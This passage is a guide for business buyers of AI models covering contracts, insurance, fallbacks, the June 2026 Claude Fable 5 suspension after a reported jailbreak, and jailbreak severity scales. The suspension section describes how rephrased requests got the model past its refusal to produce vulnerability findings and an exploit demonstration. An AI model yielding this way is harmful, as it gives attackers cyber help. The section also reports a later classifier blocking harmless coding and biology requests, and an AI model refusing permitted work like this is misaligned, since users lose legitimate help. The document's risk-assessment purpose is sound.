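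The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic treats a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential and may not train models on them. It may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them, unless a law or court requires disclosure, in which case it must normally tell the customer. A copy of whatever staff paste in still exists for 30 days, and during that time a court could order its disclosure or a thief could steal it.

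Suppose a law firm has promised a client that no outside supplier will store the client's papers. A lawyer who uploads a draft merger agreement to Fable 5 breaks that promise, even if nobody at Anthropic looks at it. The firm might not notice, because the same upload may have been acceptable with an earlier model. Before they upgrade, companies should check the retention rule against their promises to clients as well as data protection law.

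A firm in this position can apply for an exemption or use a model that the rule doesn't cover. It may also be able to keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under the scheme Anthropic announced in September, though a copy would still exist. The commercial terms also require Anthropic to destroy confidential information promptly on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. It is unclear how this fits with a fixed 30-day period, and a buyer who cares about the answer should get it in writing.

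Amazon sells Claude in two ways, and a company that chose Amazon to keep its data in one country also needs to know which one it has bought. With Claude Platform on AWS, customers authorise AWS to send their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS in a location Anthropic chooses.

### Clauses worth asking for

Buyers with enough spending power can try to change the standard terms. They are most likely to succeed where a provider already offers something similar, so the table pairs each request with the closest published precedent.

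| Clause | What to ask for | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of severe bypasses | An email within two working days of the provider confirming a universal jailbreak | OpenAI emails customers about updates that materially reduce what a service does |
| Time to mitigation | A deadline for starting work and for reporting progress | None in the terms compared above |
| Test reports | Results for the exact version the company uses | OpenAI supplies its security audit reports once a year on request |
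| Fallback model | Access to the next-best model, at no higher price, during a suspension | None in the terms compared above |
| Exit | 30 days to leave after a major change, with no further minimum spend | OpenAI allows five business days to decide |
| Money back | A refund or credit for any period of suspension | OpenAI refunds federal buyers if it discontinues a service |
| Limits on the customer's indemnity | No duty to pay for attacks that the company took reasonable steps to prevent | OpenAI's agreement for federal buyers has no customer indemnity |

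The last two precedents come from a version of OpenAI's services agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026. That version also narrows OpenAI's right to suspend customers. OpenAI can suspend an ordinary customer for breaking the rules, but it can suspend a federal customer only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary.

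That agreement shows OpenAI will accept these terms from at least one customer, but it is weak evidence of what a private company could get. Federal procurement rules explain some of the changes, and few companies buy as much as the US government. There is little other public evidence because signed contracts between private companies are mostly secret. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's June 2026 advice, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends reviewing vendor arrangements, including whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. It also suggests checking promises to customers and rules on data handling before switching to a substitute. A company can do both without the provider's agreement.

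Some of the requests in the table look much harder for a provider to grant than others. A provider can easily email customers about a jailbreak it already knows about, although it may resist describing an attack that it hasn't yet blocked. The table includes a deadline for starting work on a fix rather than finishing it, because nobody knows beforehand how long a fix will take. Almost no customer is likely to get an uncapped promise to pay for jailbreak losses, since the provider would be insuring thousands of deployments that it can't see.

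A fallback model is usually worth more than a credit for lost service. Suppose a company pays £10,000 a month for a model that supports £5,000 of profit a day, and the provider suspends it for two weeks. A full credit for the lost time is worth about £4,700, while a fallback model that preserves 80% of the profit is worth £56,000. If the company can't get both in the contract, it should therefore give up the credit. It can also secure much of the fallback's benefit without a clause by testing a second provider's model in advance.

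Buyers need to put the terms they negotiate in the right document. If OpenAI's documents conflict, the order form takes precedence, and later changes to the standard agreement generally don't affect an order form that both sides have already signed. Conditions printed on the customer's own purchase order have no effect. Anthropic accepts amendments only in writing, with both signatures. AWS states that it is not bound by extra terms in its responses to a customer's questionnaire. A supplier's answers to a security questionnaire may therefore tell a buyer a lot but may not be enforceable.

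Small companies will mostly have to accept the standard terms, but they can still avoid long commitments that make it expensive to leave. OpenAI's minimum commitments are generally not cancellable, and Amazon charges for reserved model capacity for the whole period even if the customer leaves. Paying a little more per request to be able to leave next month may be a small company's cheapest protection.

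### What certificates and audit reports show

Certificates are easier to get than contract clauses. Anthropic has a public compliance page for its certifications and audit reports, including SOC 2 Type II reports. For these reports, an independent auditor checks whether a company's controls, such as restrictions on who can open customer files, worked over a period of months. This is useful to the law firm worried about its client's papers, but it is not evidence that Claude will resist a jailbreak, because the auditor checks how the company handles data, not what users can get the model to do.

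ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certified organisation has shown an auditor that it has a system for identifying AI risks, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing its own work. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so jailbreak attempts could succeed 1% of the time against one certified company's chatbot and 40% of the time against another's, provided each company had followed its own process. A buyer should also check the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one department or product.

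AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, addresses jailbreak risk more directly by requiring outside testing that includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. The company behind it also arranges insurance for AI agents. But a certificate only shows that an agent met the standard in one configuration against the attacks the testers tried. If the customer then connects the agent to a new database, the new configuration is untested. A buyer should ask for the test report and read its attack success rates as critically as any others.

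New laws will add to the documents buyers can ask for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

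These measures are mostly about catastrophic harm, so their reports will be of little use to a retailer worried about discount codes. The incident reports they require go to the authorities, not to customers. A buyer can still ask whether it will see an auditor's findings or only a statement that an audit took place. A provider that refuses to share even a summary may also withhold information after a serious jailbreak.

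### What insurance pays for

Most companies already have insurance policies that might cover losses from a jailbreak. Insurers wrote many of these policies before chatbots could make promises or AI agents could make payments, so the wording often leaves coverage open to dispute.

| Policy | Loss it might cover | Question for the broker |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | A chatbot defames someone | Has the insurer added an AI exclusion? |
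| Professional liability | A customer relies on bad advice from a chatbot | Does advice count as the company's service if no employee gave it? |
| Cyber | An agent leaks personal data | Does a planted instruction count as a security failure if nobody broke into anything? |
| Crime | An agent pays a thief | Does the policy require the thief to have deceived an employee? |

Many companies buy crime cover against fraudsters who trick staff into sending money, often with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. If the wording requires the fraudster to deceive a person, an insurer could refuse to pay when the fraudster deceived only software. Having a person approve payments, which the company should do for other reasons too, might then bring the loss within the policy.

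In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so two shops with identical chatbots can have different cover. A company should check for these exclusions each time it renews its policy, since its insurer could add one even if the company's use of AI hasn't changed.

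Some insurers now write policies specifically for AI failures. One, developed by the start-up Armilla and sold through Lloyd's of London, pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, the Financial Times reported in May 2025. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify, but a single wrong answer, like the one that cost Air Canada about C$800, would not.

Under that condition, if a chatbot gave in to 5% of attacks when the policy began and a visitor jailbreaks it a year later, the insurer could reasonably decline to pay because the chatbot has performed as expected. Such a policy is better suited to a provider's update that suddenly weakens a model. To claim on it, the company would need a record of how the chatbot performed at the start, which the bank's regression suite, rerun every month, would supply.

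Other conditions apply to most business insurance. The company has to report a claim promptly and get the insurer's consent before it admits fault or settles. Customer service staff who want to apologise may not know this. The company must also answer the application truthfully. If it says it tests its AI systems but doesn't, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a later claim.

Liability policies also commonly exclude liabilities that a company took on by contract and would not otherwise have. The travel company's promise to defend Anthropic could fall under this exclusion. If so, the provider's standard terms would have left the company with an uncapped liability that its insurer would not cover. The company should show its broker the indemnity clause before signing, because afterwards neither the provider nor the insurer has much reason to change its terms.

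### Following one loss through

In the earlier example, a manufacturer's purchasing assistant emailed suppliers' prices to an outsider, which cost the manufacturer £400,000. Suppose the manufacturer paid its provider £40,000 in fees over the past year and has a cyber policy with a £1 million limit and a £50,000 excess, the part of each loss that the customer pays first. The policy covers claims from other companies and the cost of responding to the leak, but not the value of lost trade secrets, which cyber policies often exclude. The policy and the breakdown of the loss are invented.

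| Part of the loss | Amount | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and legal advice | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 | £0 |
| Settlements with suppliers whose prices leaked | £90,000 | £0 | £90,000 | £0 |
| Worse deals once competitors know its prices | £250,000 | £0 | £0 | £250,000 |
| Policy excess | | | −£50,000 | £50,000 |
| Total | £400,000 | £0 | £100,000 | £300,000 |

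The provider pays nothing because the leak is not a copyright claim and the provider broke no promise. Even if the manufacturer somehow proved a breach and recovered the full £40,000 cap, it would still be at least £260,000 out of pocket. Doubling the insurance limit to £2 million would change nothing, because the loss is well below the existing limit and the shortfall comes from the kind of loss the manufacturer suffered. If the policy had an AI exclusion, the manufacturer would bear the whole £400,000.

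The earlier estimate also predicted about one such attack a year if the manufacturer used the weaker model with wide permissions. An insurer that knew this would expect to pay £100,000 every year, and would charge more than that or refuse cover, because insurance works for rare losses. If the assistant can see only the week's quotes and can't send messages, a successful attack costs £2,000. That is well below the excess, so the manufacturer would pay it without making a claim. The policy would then be for attacks nobody had foreseen, and the manufacturer could probably buy it for much less.

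## How one reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

A company can also lose money when its provider's model becomes unavailable, even if nobody has attacked the company. In June 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after researchers at Amazon found a way past its guardrails. Customers could not have predicted this from a jailbreak score, because Fable 5's guardrails were among the strongest on the market.

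### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails for vetted partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, got cybersecurity help that the guardrails should have blocked, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but did not name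 them.

On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models kept working.

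On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it worked on Amazon's cloud the same day. Google's and Microsoft's customers got it back soon afterwards.

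### What the researchers had found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known security holes and new code with holes they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but did similar work when the researchers asked differently. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

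Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. A customer who read only the first statement would have thought the finding less serious than it was.

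Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. By this measure, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no additional capability on the code in the report.

Without the report, outsiders can't tell what the same approach might have produced with harder code. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it might find one that Haiku would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models, but neither the company nor Moussouris describes a test on harder code.

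### The dispute over the order

Moussouris called the directive "misguided". She argued mainly that defenders need a model that can repair code, explain the repair and test it, and that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience handling vulnerability reports.

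About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that they thought the jailbreak showed no unique hacking ability, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence that security staff wanted the model back, but it adds little to what Anthropic and Moussouris reported about the jailbreak.

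The government gave several reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not say which military uses he meant. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the jailbreak as the reason. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the government acted "reluctantly".

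In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the rules didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Sacks's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while a source at Anthropic described a sudden deadline with no details of the threat. Amodei probably declined to withdraw Fable 5, but it is less clear that he refused to fix it. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic built one over the next two weeks.

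The jailbreak may also have been more the trigger for the order than the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

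Amazon has said little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent his concern about every leading model, including those from other labs. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* raised the possibility of commercial rivalry. But Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, and the shutdown affected its own cloud business too, according to Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*, so harming Anthropic would have cost Amazon money.

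Few outside experts publicly defended the order. One supporter, the software company Codenotary, called it reasonable on cybersecurity and national security grounds in a short blog post, *Why the U.S. Government Was Right to Suspend Anthropic's Mythos 5* (2026). The unnamed companies that called officials may have agreed, but they have not argued for the order publicly.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. If that was the test, a model's capability mattered more than the strength of its guardrails, and a weaker model with much worse guardrails would have stayed online. A company that buys the most capable model available would therefore face a higher risk of losing access to it, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

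The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model receive only its answers, never the model, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. But customers can't rely on that argument to keep a model running. The government withdrew the order a week after one customer challenged it in court, after the model had been offline for 18 days. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of future models.

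### The fix and its price

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new guardrails and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

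The 99% figure applies only to this one technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The fix also may not have denied attackers much, because blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which had done the same work in Anthropic's own tests. The new classifier would matter more for code that only Fable 5 could break.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* argued that the change made defenders' work harder.

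Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful for defence. It did, at least until September, when Fable 5.1's looser guardrails let customers ask openly for much of the work that Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

### What customers lost

Customers got almost no notice. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on the day of the order and apologised for the disruption. One user describes in *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* finding an email about the suspension on Saturday morning.

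Copilot users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model from the same menu. The Next Web's *Anthropic Fable 5 vs OpenAI GPT 5.5 benchmark comparison* reported that developers went back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models, and called this a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. According to Cheong and Applegate's *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project*, British business owner Sean McDonnell lost the model mid-project but had a backup plan.

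Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, reported the most serious harm of any customer. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It also claimed that Fable 5 was "integral" to building and running its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). That claim is probably overstated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion also had a reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms, because it wanted an urgent court order.

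The shutdown also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, and banks and government agencies lost a tool they had used to look for security flaws in their own systems.

Little is documented beyond these cases, and nobody seems to have published a survey of affected companies or a reliable estimate of their losses. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged the immediate impact limited because the model was so new. Business customers of Copilot also needed an administrator to turn Fable 5 on, and many administrators would not have done so in three days. The same order six months after launch could have caused far more damage, because by then companies would have built products on the model.

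### Choosing a fallback

The cheapest fallback is another model from the same provider, which would have been enough in June. A fallback from a second provider would also work if the first provider went offline or closed the customer's account. The fallback should preferably be somewhat less capable than the main model, since a government that restricts one model for its capabilities may also restrict similarly capable models.

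A third option is to run an open-weight model on the company's own computers. EisnerAmper's *Fable 5 suspension facts and timeline* recommends this as a stopgap, though it says such models don't match the best hosted ones. This option makes most sense for a company outside the United States that must keep working if the US government restricts several providers at once. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?*, written for British organisations, calls dependence on a foreign provider a single point of failure, but says no British model competes with Fable 5.

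Gartner advises companies not to accept the provider's automatic fallback for everything. A weaker model may use tools differently or refuse at a different point, so it may be fine for summarising meetings but dangerous for an agent that changes live systems. For some work the best fallback is a person, and Gartner recommends telling the business beforehand which work that is.

To be able to switch models, the company should keep its prompts, test cases and tool descriptions in its own files, and specify the model in one place. It also needs to know where it uses the model. Greenberg Traurig advises checking for aliases and for software that automatically adopts the newest version, since either can connect a company to a model nobody there chose.

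The company should also check the fallback model's data-retention rules against its own promises to clients. Copilot users didn't have this problem in June because the other Claude models in Copilot kept no data.

### What retesting costs and when it pays

A company can first check whether a fallback does the job. OM Concepts' *Plan for the model going away* suggests running twenty real cases through it and counting retries, human corrections and the cost of each usable answer. Twenty cases are enough to expose a plainly worse model, but too few to show that the fallback is safe. By the rule of three, twenty cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 15%. The company therefore also needs to run its attack conversations and their harmless twins through the fallback.

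The bank from the earlier example can work out whether to do this in advance. Its chatbot handles about 1,300 conversations a day. If half of those customers phoned instead, at £5 a call, each day without the chatbot would cost about £3,300. A 19-day suspension would cost about £62,000 if the bank waited it out, but it could start testing another model on the first morning. If that took eight days, and switching to a model it had already tested took one, preparing in advance would save seven days, or about £23,000.

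If the bank retests the second model twice a year at £2,000 a time, the preparation pays for itself only if the yearly chance of losing the main model is above about 17%. The same calculation gives very different answers for other workloads (all figures are invented):

| Workload | Cost of a day without a model | Days saved by testing in advance | Yearly cost of testing | Yearly chance of losing the model at which testing pays |
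|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo-writing assistant | £100 | 1 | £500 | Never |
| Bank's chatbot | £3,300 | 7 | £4,000 | 17% |
| Coding assistant for 50 programmers | £5,000 | 2 | £1,000 | 10% |
| Fraud-screening agent | £40,000 | 10 | £20,000 | 5% |

Nobody can estimate the chance of another government suspension from a single case. But a fallback also helps when a provider has a long outage, retires a model, raises its price or suspends the customer's account, so the company should count all of these. On that basis, the fraud-screening agent almost certainly justifies a tested fallback, and the coding assistant probably does. The bank could reasonably decide either way. If the memo assistant is unavailable, staff can write their own memos for a few days.

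OM Concepts notes that a fallback model costing five times as much as the main one is acceptable for a week but not as a permanent replacement.

### Staff nationality

Under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. In the June order, a foreign national meant anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. Because Anthropic suspended access for everyone, its customers did not have to sort their staff by nationality. If a provider becomes able to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only a company's foreign nationals.

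Greenberg Traurig recommends finding out which foreign nationals can reach a restricted model, including indirectly through automated tools that pass on their requests. This is worthwhile for an American company that employs both Americans and foreign nationals, particularly one like Legion whose developers work abroad. The company should involve an employment lawyer, because using nationality to decide who gets a work tool can lead to discrimination claims. A company whose staff are nearly all outside the United States gains little from this check and should spend the money on a fallback.

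Greenberg Traurig also suggests recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. A company that has to explain a bad answer months later will need to know which model gave it.

The company should practise switching to the fallback by sending it some real work for an hour on a quiet day. It should also retest the main model before switching back after a suspension. Fable 5 returned in July under the same name but with a different classifier, so a product that worked on 12 June might have had some harmless requests blocked on 1 July.

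## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure this. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Providers need a scale like this because jailbreaks will keep turning up. In June, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis of the scale in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

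### The four axes

Capability gain and breadth describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models already do the same | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
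| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

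Capability gain depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected security holes and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to identify them, which lowers the capability gain score. A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at prompting.

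If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores, and a table in Anthropic's post converts the total into low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials. Without the stop rule, the SQL injection example could have received points for being easy and public.

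Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 64 CJS-1 jailbreaks, so a buyer shouldn't compare providers by counting their jailbreaks or averaging the jailbreaks' levels.

Scorers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to warrant a response by itself, nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with another known problem.

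Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It gives no timetable for less severe jailbreaks.

Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a trick that gives slight help with many tasks, works for novices on the first try, and is public would total 13 (1 + 4 + 4 + 4). A technique that gives expert-level help with equally many tasks, but is laborious and secret, would total only 8 (4 + 4 + 0 + 0). It may be right to deal with the public trick first. But if the secret technique leaks, its total immediately rises to 12, so a company that relies on a score needs to know when it was last updated.

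### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a score can also fall. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a critical flaw in Log4j, logging software that thousands of other programs relied on. Anthropic compares two hypothetical cases: someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, or does the same today, when every scanner detects it.

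Suppose also that the technique finds only this flaw, works at the first try, and stays secret with a trusted tester. A scorer might then reason as follows:

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner finds it |
| Breadth | 0, because it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Not scored |
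| Discoverability | 0, because it is secret | Not scored |
| Result | Above CJS-0, with a good reason to raise it | CJS-0 |

The two zeros in the 2021 column keep the total down, although the flaw threatened systems worldwide. The raising rule is meant for cases like this, since one of Anthropic's reasons for using it is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

The model does the same thing in both columns. The score falls because an attacker no longer needs the model, though a company still running an unpatched copy of Log4j is in as much danger as before.

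### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June is a harder case, because people can reasonably disagree on every axis.

| Axis | Case for a low score | Case for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Nobody has published a test of the technique on harder code |
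| Breadth | It unblocked one kind of behaviour | It found several vulnerabilities, so it can't score 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The researchers needed several manual steps to make test scripts from the output | Getting the output took little skill at prompting |
| Discoverability | The researchers reported it privately | They found it within days of the model's release, so others could have too |

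On Anthropic's evidence, capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. If a sceptic gave capability gain a 1, those rows would count towards the total, and the level would probably rise above zero.

The sceptic could justify that 1 in a few ways. The comparison with weaker models covers only the code in the report, but the axis measures how far the technique could take an attacker, and Fable 5 might find something in harder code that the weaker models would miss. The comparison is also fair only if the weaker models would do the work for an ordinary customer, with their own guardrails on. And according to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the time or expertise a harmful task needs, even when other tools can do that task, and Fable 5 might have been faster than the weaker models.

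Given Anthropic's tests, zero is still the better-supported score for the code in the report. The score for the technique itself is less certain, and testing the technique on flaws that only the strongest models can find would settle it.

Even an agreed CJS-0 might not have kept Fable 5 online, if officials were judging the model's capability rather than the jailbreak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

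On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes. Ferreira's headline doesn't list discoverability. If the Forum has dropped it, a secret technique and one widely shared on social media could get the same rating, and a company would have to check for itself how public a jailbreak is.

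The move to the Forum matters mostly because of its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A scale that OpenAI and Meta also used would let a buyer compare jailbreaks across most of the big American providers.

The Frontier Model Forum's severity system is still only a proposal, and there is no public sign yet that any provider has adopted it. It is also very new; the Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing on jailbreak severity in early September. For now, a buyer who hears that a jailbreak was "medium" should ask whether the provider used the Forum's system, Anthropic's draft or a scale of its own.

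### What happened when software security tried this

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other established systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. The scores barely varied between types of attack, so they would be little help in deciding what to fix first. Language models supplied assessments for the study, which may explain some of the similarity, but the result is still a fair reason to want a separate scale instead of using CVSS itself.

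CVSS has been useful as a common language for describing vulnerabilities, but it worked poorly when organisations used it to decide what to fix first. For years the US government set its agencies' patching deadlines mainly by CVSS score, although the score doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

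Security teams have since added two other tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features and data from security companies. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can give the same coverage as CVSS for an eighth of the work, so a company might patch 1,000 vulnerabilities instead of 8,000. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. The user answers questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the answers lead to an action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC in directive BOD 26-04.

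The CJS scale is most like CVSS, which measures severity rather than the likelihood of an attack. Discoverability gives some indication of likelihood, but it is a much cruder measure than EPSS, which draws on evidence of real attacks. Nobody has a comparable public record for jailbreaks, because the evidence is in the logs of providers and their customers. In the logs that Cisco Talos found, criminals mostly just claimed to have permission. This suggests that a severity score would be a poor guide to what criminals do, since a CJS-4 jailbreak might be used less than such claims.

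Companies that adopt CJS levels will also be tempted to repeat the mistake made with CVSS by writing rules such as "act on anything at CJS-3 or above".

### Who does the scoring

The obvious objection to Anthropic's draft is that providers would grade their own failures. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, which some do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI finds that labs listen but "contest severity" and set their own timetables for fixes.

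Anthropic can reply that a published method is better than a private one because outsiders can redo the scoring and say where they disagree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves want developers to share their severity rubrics. The rule against lowering a level also limits what a provider can do under pressure. But the rule protects only the final level, and the most important judgement, the score for capability gain, comes earlier. If a provider scores capability gain as zero, the process ends before the rule can apply.

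Outside scorers would have biases too, because a researcher hoping for a bounty and a company selling AI security both benefit from a high score. A sensible compromise would be for the provider and the person who reported the jailbreak to each publish their own score for every axis, so readers can see where they differ.

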